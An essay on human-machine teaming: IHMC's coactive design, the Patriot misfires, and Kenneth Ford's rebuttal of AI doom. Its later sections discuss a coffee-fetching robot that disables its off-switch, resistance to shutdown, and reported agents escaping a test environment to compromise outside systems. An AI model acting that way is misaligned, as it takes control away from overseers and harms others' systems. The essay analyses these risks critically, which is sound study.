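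Their criticism applies more to later users of the scale than to its inventors, Sheridan and Verplank, who had meant it for a single decision. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

### The seven myths

A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended abandoning the debate over levels. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, used the report as the occasion for a broader attack. They listed seven mistaken beliefs:

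- Autonomy is a single quantity.
- Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning research.
- Autonomy is a "widget", a component that one can add to a system.
- Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
- Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
- Machines with more autonomy simply replace or multiply human abilities.
- Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

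Much of the argument rests on a distinction between self-sufficiency, or what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, or what people allow it to do without permission. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency dared to allow, so some of their abilities went unused. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Self-sufficiency also depends on the setting. A household thermostat runs itself very well indoors, but it would not do so outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that no machine, and no person, is autonomous without qualification.

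Bradshaw and colleagues objected to seeing machines as multipliers, arguing that a machine's help changes the task as well as speeding it up. Someone with a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set goals and monitor progress, which takes different skills. The objection is awkward for the programme, because Hayes and Ford had compared AI to hydraulics that amplify our muscles. Bradshaw and colleagues' account is better than the hydraulic one, and is close to what Hutchins had said about tools in 1995.

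Other parts of the argument are less secure. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) later listed the belief that automation reduces the need for manpower as a myth of military automation. But automation sometimes does reduce that need, as the life-support software in Houston did. Bradshaw and colleagues also predicted that even the brightest machines would remain limited in how generally they could reason for the foreseeable future. Language models have made that prediction look much less safe than it did in 2013.

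### The Patriot missile

The deadliest example in the department's essays is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) reported that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the Iraq war in March and April 2003. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

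The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate suspected a "lack of vigilance" among the crews. The laboratory, where Hawley worked, traced the problem to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests going back to the 1980s had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers had not fixed this and had kept looking for a technological solution. Crew training and procedures had not addressed the weakness either. Commanders, encouraged by the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, told crews to react quickly and trust it. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army had cut it after 1991. The Army also often gave the key positions to its least experienced people and soon reassigned them. One officer explained, in the essay's paraphrase, that they had thought automation did not need well-trained crews.

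Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the Army to go back to manual control, so it had turned the crew into supervisors who watched the software and stepped in when it was wrong. The laboratory concluded that this job needs more expertise than the old one. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw wrote that it takes several years of full-time effort to become competent, which is still well short of expert.

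This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 column's boldest claim, that cognitive tools give non-experts the abilities of experts. In nine cases, novice crews using a Patriot got results that no unaided expert could have matched. In the other two, they needed to recognise that the machine was wrong, and using it had not given them that ability. Deep Blue's operator can't recognise the machine's mistakes either, but the worst outcome there is a lost game of chess.

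It is less certain that expert crews would have held their fire. The laboratory and the Army's air-defence school tested training in which expert operators taught difficult cases, and the essay reports positive results but no figures. Nobody compared expert and novice crews on the two fatal engagements, and even an expert has only moments to overrule the software. Better classification software might also have saved the aircraft. The case for expertise is strongest where designers know that the machine makes mistakes they cannot remove, which was the Army's situation in 2003.

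### Coactive design, worked for one task

The essays on myths were mostly criticism, but Matthew Johnson, a researcher at IHMC, and his colleagues there and in the Netherlands offered a method called coactive design. In this method, designers work out how a machine and its users depend on each other before deciding what to automate. The design must meet three requirements. Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means that each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence the other. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named observability and directability as the two basic requirements.

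Johnson and colleagues divide the method into three processes, which designers repeat as the system develops:

1. Identify the interdependence. The designers break the task into steps and list what each step requires. For each step they name a possible performer and possible helpers, and judge how well each could do its part. They then work out who needs to see, predict or direct what.
2. Choose and build mechanisms that meet those needs.
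3. Check what each mechanism has done to the rest of the system, since a change in one place can create a new dependency elsewhere.

A guide dog shows why the last process matters. The dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The judgements in the first process go into a colour-coded interdependence analysis table. For a performer, green means able to do the step alone, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a helper, green means that help makes the step more efficient, yellow that it makes the step more reliable, orange that the performer cannot manage without it, and red that no help is possible.

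IHMC used the method in the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The first round, in 2013, took place in simulation. One task was to pick up a hose with a humanoid robot called Atlas, which an operator controlled from a distance over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The main judgements for that task, put into words, were these:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
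|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the hose | Able, and has to balance alone | Can hardly help with balance, because of the delay | Worked hard on reliable walking |
| Recognise the hose | Unable | Finds it easy on video | Made a virtual hose for the operator to drag into place, so the robot knew where the real one was |
| Position the hand | Able, but not fully reliable | Able, but not fully reliable | Supported both, with a virtual arm that turned red if a position was impossible |
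| Check the grip | Unable | Able, with a suitable view | Built a 3D view that the operator could turn to see past the hand |

The team learned the value of the table partly by building a script that ignored it. They recorded the movements of a successful grasp and lift and had the robot replay them automatically. The script failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. They then made the script run one step at a time with a preview of each movement, which gave the operator observability and predictability, but an operator who saw a bad movement coming could still only abort. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

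In the five competition runs of the hose task, the operator used 50 of these scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

The colours are only as reliable as the designers' judgement, and some will go out of date. The team decided not to write software to recognise the hose because they thought it would never be as reliable as a person. That was a reasonable use of nine months in 2013, but "never" was too strong, and a team today would have to fill in that row again.

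### What the Robotics Challenge showed

IHMC won the virtual round with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and MIT third with 34. DARPA had limited communication to encourage autonomy, and the IHMC team expected a penalty for involving the operator so much. The penalty was small, as the team scored 95 for saving bandwidth and the best of the nine listed teams scored 99.

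IHMC finished second out of 17 teams in the December 2013 trials, which used real robots, according to the abstract of Johnson's paper on the event. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams attempted a course that included driving a car, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that only three completed all eight tasks within the hour. IHMC was one of them, scoring eight points according to Servo Magazine, and finished second to the South Korean team KAIST.

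Johnson and colleagues say coactive design helped them in the virtual round by letting them do a task in several ways, recover when something went wrong, and avoid wasting time automating what the operator did easily. The most persuasive evidence comes from the hose task. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands, but three of the five runs also needed the older method of moving each joint separately and would have failed without it. A team pressed for time might have dropped that method because it was used so rarely.

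The rankings are much weaker evidence, because the teams differed in their programmers, their operators and often their robots, and no team ran the course both with and without coactive design. The other teams may also have worked in a similar way to IHMC. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who entered the finals with a rival team, found surprisingly similar approaches across the field, especially among the best teams using Atlas (*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*). No robot was fully autonomous or fully under manual control. According to The Robot Report, the leader of the third-placed team described its division of labour in much the same terms as IHMC's. Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* reports that DARPA had asked for other teams to be allowed to use IHMC's software after the trials, which would make the teams even harder to compare.

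Good design did not prevent mistakes either. All of the top six teams in the finals had a major operator error, and a software bug that IHMC had missed in testing helped cause a fall on the stairs. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the operators were the source of the robots' good performance and of many of their failures, and that research on human-robot interaction would be the cheapest way to improve results. This conclusion supports IHMC's decision to work on human-machine teamwork more than it supports IHMC's particular solution.

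In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) correlated the teams' methods of interaction with their performance. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the abilities of operator and robot, and if they combined data from several sensors in views that the operator could change. IHMC's design had both features, but a correlation among at most 23 teams cannot separate the effects of these features from those of money or talent. In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that the schedule had limited their experimentation.

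An experiment could compare how the same operators perform with the same robot, with and without the virtual arm. This would test the arm but not the design method, because Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented these features without coactive design. To test the method, researchers would have to give several teams of designers the same problem and teach only some of them to use the tables.

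### Tools or teammates?

In 2011 Johnson and colleagues predicted that machines would become "less like tools and more like teammates". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks this is the wrong ambition. In his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he argues that computers differ from people too much for human teamwork to be a good model, and that designers who follow it will miss what computers do best. He prefers "supertools", which automate a great deal but leave people in control and clearly responsible for the result.

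The IHMC group's papers contain much of an answer to the objection to calling machines "teammates". Klein and colleagues never claimed that a machine could be a full partner, and Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that only people are held responsible for consequences. By "teammate" they mean something that coordinates well. They consider the word "tool" too narrow because it suggests that only the user takes the initiative, whereas a good partner also gives unrequested warnings. Shneiderman also rejects the single scale from human control to automation, and holds that a design can have plenty of both.

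Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "teammate". John Carff, who operated IHMC's robot, told a local reporter that with the virtual arm "we can preview the path it's going to take" before letting the robot move. Shneiderman could call that an excellent tool. The two sides still differ over how people should think of the machine, since Klein and colleagues wanted people to understand it as an agent taking part in the work. If Proudfoot is right about how readily people see minds in machines, calling one a teammate may lead them to expect judgement that it lacks, and the Patriot crews already trusted their system too much. Shneiderman has the stronger argument about the word, but the three requirements of coactive design apply whether or not the machine is called a teammate.

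### Do explanations help?

A machine can also make itself observable by explaining its decisions, which became the subject of much of Hoffman's later work. In *Measures for Explainable AI* (2023), he, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman describe ways to test whether an explanation helps. They distinguish between the quality of the explanation, the user's satisfaction with it, and whether the user understands the system, trusts it to the right extent and performs better with it. The distinctions matter because people often overestimate how well they understand something. A Patriot operator might be satisfied with the explanation for a wrong classification and fire, so asking users only whether they liked an explanation cannot show designers whether it helped.

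## 2014 to 2026: Ford's case against AI doom and the test of more capable machines

While IHMC's engineers were preparing for the Robotics Challenge finals, several well-known people began to warn that AI might destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave warnings of their own. Ford thought such critics had misunderstood the field. He replied in the 2015 article "Cognitive Orthoses", written with Hayes, Glymour and the IHMC computer scientist James Allen. The article is short and polemical, and its argument about danger runs roughly as follows:

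1. Critics used to say that AI was impossible. Within about a decade they switched to saying that it was inevitable and dangerous, as critics of flight had done before them.
2. People imagine machines as rivals because AI's traditional goal was to imitate people, and because researchers judged machines by comparing them with people.
3. Dangerous machines in fiction were often a hazard because they were "too human", and not because they were too intelligent. The main example is HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
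4. Applied AI does not need to build artificial humans, since there are cheaper ways of making people. Its proper goal is to extend human abilities, and its products have mostly been good for society.
5. So computers will become "amplifiers and teammates", as many already have, and not rivals.

The first step proves little, because someone who thought a technology impossible and then saw it working has good reason to start asking whether it is safe. Ford and colleagues' examples of this change of opinion also include splitting the atom, which people were right to worry about.

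### Did anyone try to ban flight?

The article's comparison with flight depends on the claim that, by the 1920s, books were arguing that flight should be illegal by international agreement and lobbyists in many capitals, including Washington, were pressing for laws against it. Ford repeated this almost word for word in Silicon Republic's *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight* (2015), and neither version names a book, a lobbyist or a bill.

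The best-known campaigns of the period were about war. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and delegates to the Geneva disarmament conference of the early 1930s debated abolishing military aircraft. The historian Waqar Zaidi described many such schemes in a 2011 paper on proposals for the international control of aviation. Some would also have put civil airlines under international control, but that is much less than forbidding people to fly. Somebody may have campaigned for a complete ban, but the claim needs a source before it can support an argument about AI. The article is probably also wrong that a president of the National Academy of Sciences called flight impossible in the Wright brothers' day. The famous sceptic was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who never held that office.

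The actual history of flight is less helpful to Ford, and if AI is like flight, that history is a reason to regulate AI. People who feared bombing in the 1920s were right about what aircraft would do to cities. Civil flying became safer partly because governments licensed pilots and inspected aircraft. The United States began doing this under a 1926 law that the aviation industry had wanted.

### Ford's later statements

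Ford kept comparing AI with flight for years. In EMBC's *Kenneth Ford*, the abstract of a conference talk, he wrote that he would point out the parallel rather than go into the arguments about danger. In a 2019 version, he promised to briefly discuss AI's perils, "real and imagined", so by then he evidently thought some of them were real.

On STEM-Talk in October 2017, co-host Dawn Kernagis asked Ford about Musk and other vocal critics, and the show notes linked to the 2015 article. Ford lectured on the subject in Ocala and Pensacola in January 2018. IHMC's notice, *Video of Ken Ford's lecture on AI now available*, presented the lecture as a more positive alternative to Musk's view. In *ai: amplifying intelligence*, a magazine preview of the Ocala lecture, Ford said the claim that we should fear our machines was so weak that it was "semi-humorous". He added that nobody was trying to create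 a "stand-alone reasoning machine" with human traits, like the ones in science-fiction films.

That was a risky claim to make about the field in 2018. DeepMind, founded in 2010, described its mission as solving intelligence. In its charter, published a few months after the lecture, OpenAI stated its aim of building highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Ford could reply that neither company wanted its machines to have human traits, but Bostrom was worried about stand-alone reasoning machines without them.

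In 2018 Ford became one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. In its final report, in 2021, the commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. A report by 15 people is poor evidence of Ford's own views, but it does show that he worked on a body that took some dangers of AI seriously. These dangers come largely from what people do with machines, and thinking of AI as an amplifier does not reduce them, because an amplifier also strengthens people who mean harm.

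Listeners to his podcast have asked him about the subject since chatbots became popular. In STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn discuss chatbots, termites, kratom, ketosis* (2023), one asked whether he agreed with the open letter from more than a thousand people in technology calling for a pause in AI development. In STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn on AI, Alzheimer's, global security, keto vs low carb* (2024), another asked what had become of the commission's recommendations. Your Brain Explained's interview *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?* is undated but must come from 2025 or later, because it introduces Ford as CEO Emeritus and he stepped down as chief executive in January 2025. According to its summary, he explains why AI products might be "lying to us more than we think" and how AI is helping to solve some of humanity's biggest problems.

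The newest listener questions are much more alarming. In the October 26, 2026 episode, *From rogue AI agents to factchecking AI*, Kernagis and Ford took up a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Other listeners asked what Ford would do as "AI Czar", and whether to take the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic at face value when they called for slower development. The show notes for these episodes list the questions but not Ford's answers, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind.

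### Danger without human motives

The best reply to the 2015 article is in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems designed to pursue goals will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevent it. These behaviours are useful for achieving almost any goal, so a system does not need an instinct for survival or a wish for power to adopt them.

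Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that fetches coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance someone will switch the robot off on the way. Its chance of success is 90% if it leaves the switch alone, but 100% if it can disable the switch without hindering its task. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which can work this out, will disable the switch. It has no fear of death, and its goal doesn't account for the possibility that people might have a good reason to stop it.

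Bostrom added that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so we cannot assume that it will have good values. Academics were already discussing his book before Ford's article appeared, for instance Brundage (2015) in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. But Ford and colleagues mention only unnamed "futurist thinkers" who fear that machines will treat us like pets, and they don't discuss the argument about goals.

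HAL is also a poor example for them. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL is designed to report information accurately but has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. It turns on the astronauts when it faces disconnection. Clarke gives HAL a human manner and something like guilt, but the plot depends on its conflicting instructions and its refusal to be switched off, problems that a machine with no personality could also have.

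Ford's argument does answer a cruder fear, that a machine will come to resent or envy us merely because it is intelligent, since nothing about intelligence requires resentment or envy. His remark about machines being "too human" may even have gained some force, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of deception and self-preservation. A model could learn to act like a jealous rival even if nobody intended it to.

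The argument from goals also does not show that people will build systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly, or that such a system could defeat attempts to stop it. Russell thinks designers can avoid the problem by making machines uncertain about what people want, so that an attempt to switch a machine off gives it evidence that it may be doing something wrong. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far less hopeful. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if developers build it soon and with anything like modern methods.

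Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate while backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger knows the technology well, but a figure like 10% is hard to assess because there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. A source in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such numbers a "gut feeling".

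Evidence about what the machines can do is more useful. The same Axios article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control of AI. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

That report came out in February, and at least one incident since then has involved some of these abilities. Kernagis and Ford say that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment, got online and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another listener asked about reports that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, and wondered whether people were supervising it less or finding it harder to understand what goes on inside it.

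None of this amounts to a machine taking over, but it bears on Ford's conclusion because, by IHMC's own standard, making machines more capable can make them worse teammates. Coactive design requires that people can observe, predict and direct a machine that works with them. An agent that leaves its test environment fails at least the last two requirements. GPT-6 Astra is also harder to observe than its predecessors, if the reports about it are right.

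### What should be built and what will be

The 2015 article says that a principal goal of applied AI "is and should be" to amplify human abilities, and ends by predicting that computers will do so. It therefore makes three separate claims, about what the goal is, what it should be and what computers will do. Someone could agree with the article about what AI should be for and still expect companies to build something else.

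Money strongly influences whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Omohundro (2015) noted in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* that major corporations had just invested billions of dollars in the field, and expected much more to follow. A company that pays for AI wants the work done, so it will buy a tool that helps its staff if that is the best way to do the work, and a machine that replaces them if that is cheaper. Ford and his colleagues have explained how to design tools that help staff, but they cannot make anyone choose them.

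If people and machines together always did better than either alone, employers would keep people in the system out of self-interest, and Ford's prediction would follow from his design advice. The prediction therefore depends a good deal on whether the combination is best.

### Do people and machines do best together?

The largest review of the evidence is "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT. They collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and how well they did together, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

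The answer depended on the comparison. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but the combination did worse than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Ford's examples fit the first result, since a person sees better with eyeglasses than without them, and Deep Blue's operator played better chess with the machine than he would have alone. But an employer who could use the machine alone would care more about the second comparison.

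The result also depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced the AI's performance by 0.54. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

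A little arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*, and a person checks its answers. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The change in accuracy is then

*c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*.

A person checking a machine's answers might correct half of its mistakes and spoil a tenth of its right answers. If the machine is right 70% of the time, this person raises accuracy to 78%, but if it is right 90% of the time, they lower accuracy to 86%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. As machines improve, people have to become better at judging when to overrule them just to avoid doing harm, a problem the Patriot crews faced with far less time to think.

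This result does not show that combinations do worse in general. Most of the comparisons involved decisions, such as classifying an image, where the person usually saw the AI's answer before making the final choice. On tasks that involved creating something, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner, by 0.19, though this estimate came from few comparisons and was not statistically significant. Few of the experiments gave each partner the parts of a task it did best. The AI systems tested are also old by now.

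Experiments with language models published in 2025 gave mixed results. In "GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks", Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases that required decisions about treatment. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and they scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others. But they did only about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the study found no sign that the doctors improved on the model's own performance.

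Members of the public did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They reported the results in "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions" (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always pick up a model's correct suggestions.

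That result counts against the 1997 claim that such tools give non-experts the abilities of experts. But it is also the best evidence in this group for Ford's more basic idea that researchers should measure the whole system. A test of the models alone would have suggested that the public had an excellent medical adviser. The models had the knowledge, but users could not get at it. This is a problem of fit between users and models, and better design might solve much of it.

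### What a person can still add

Newer models are stronger, but unevenly. In August 2026 a listener asked Kernagis and Ford about a Harvard study of current language models. By the listener's account, the models do extremely well on medical licensing exams and often reach the correct diagnosis, but are still weak at differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms and works out how to tell them apart. Another listener had heard of an AI that advised someone to walk to a nearby car wash, although the car had to be there to be washed. Both reports are second-hand. If the first is accurate, a doctor who is good at differential diagnosis can still add a skill the model lacks.

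How much a weaker partner can add depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a machine diagnoses 80% of a set of hard cases correctly and doctors working alone diagnose 40%. If the doctors were as likely to solve the cases the machine gets wrong as any others, they would solve 40% of that 20%, or 8% of all cases. Together they could then reach 88%, but only if the doctors deferred to the machine whenever it was right. If the doctors failed on every case the machine got wrong, the two together could not exceed 80%. Doctors also do things that a test of diagnosis leaves out, such as examining the patient and taking responsibility for the treatment.

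Neither a machine's score nor the gap between its score and an expert's can show whether an employer should keep a person in the system. To test this with the newest models, an experiment would have to give the same tasks to experts alone, models alone and experts using the models, and have graders mark the results without knowing which group produced them. It should include decisions and open-ended work, because the 2024 review found hints that people and machines together might do best on open-ended work.
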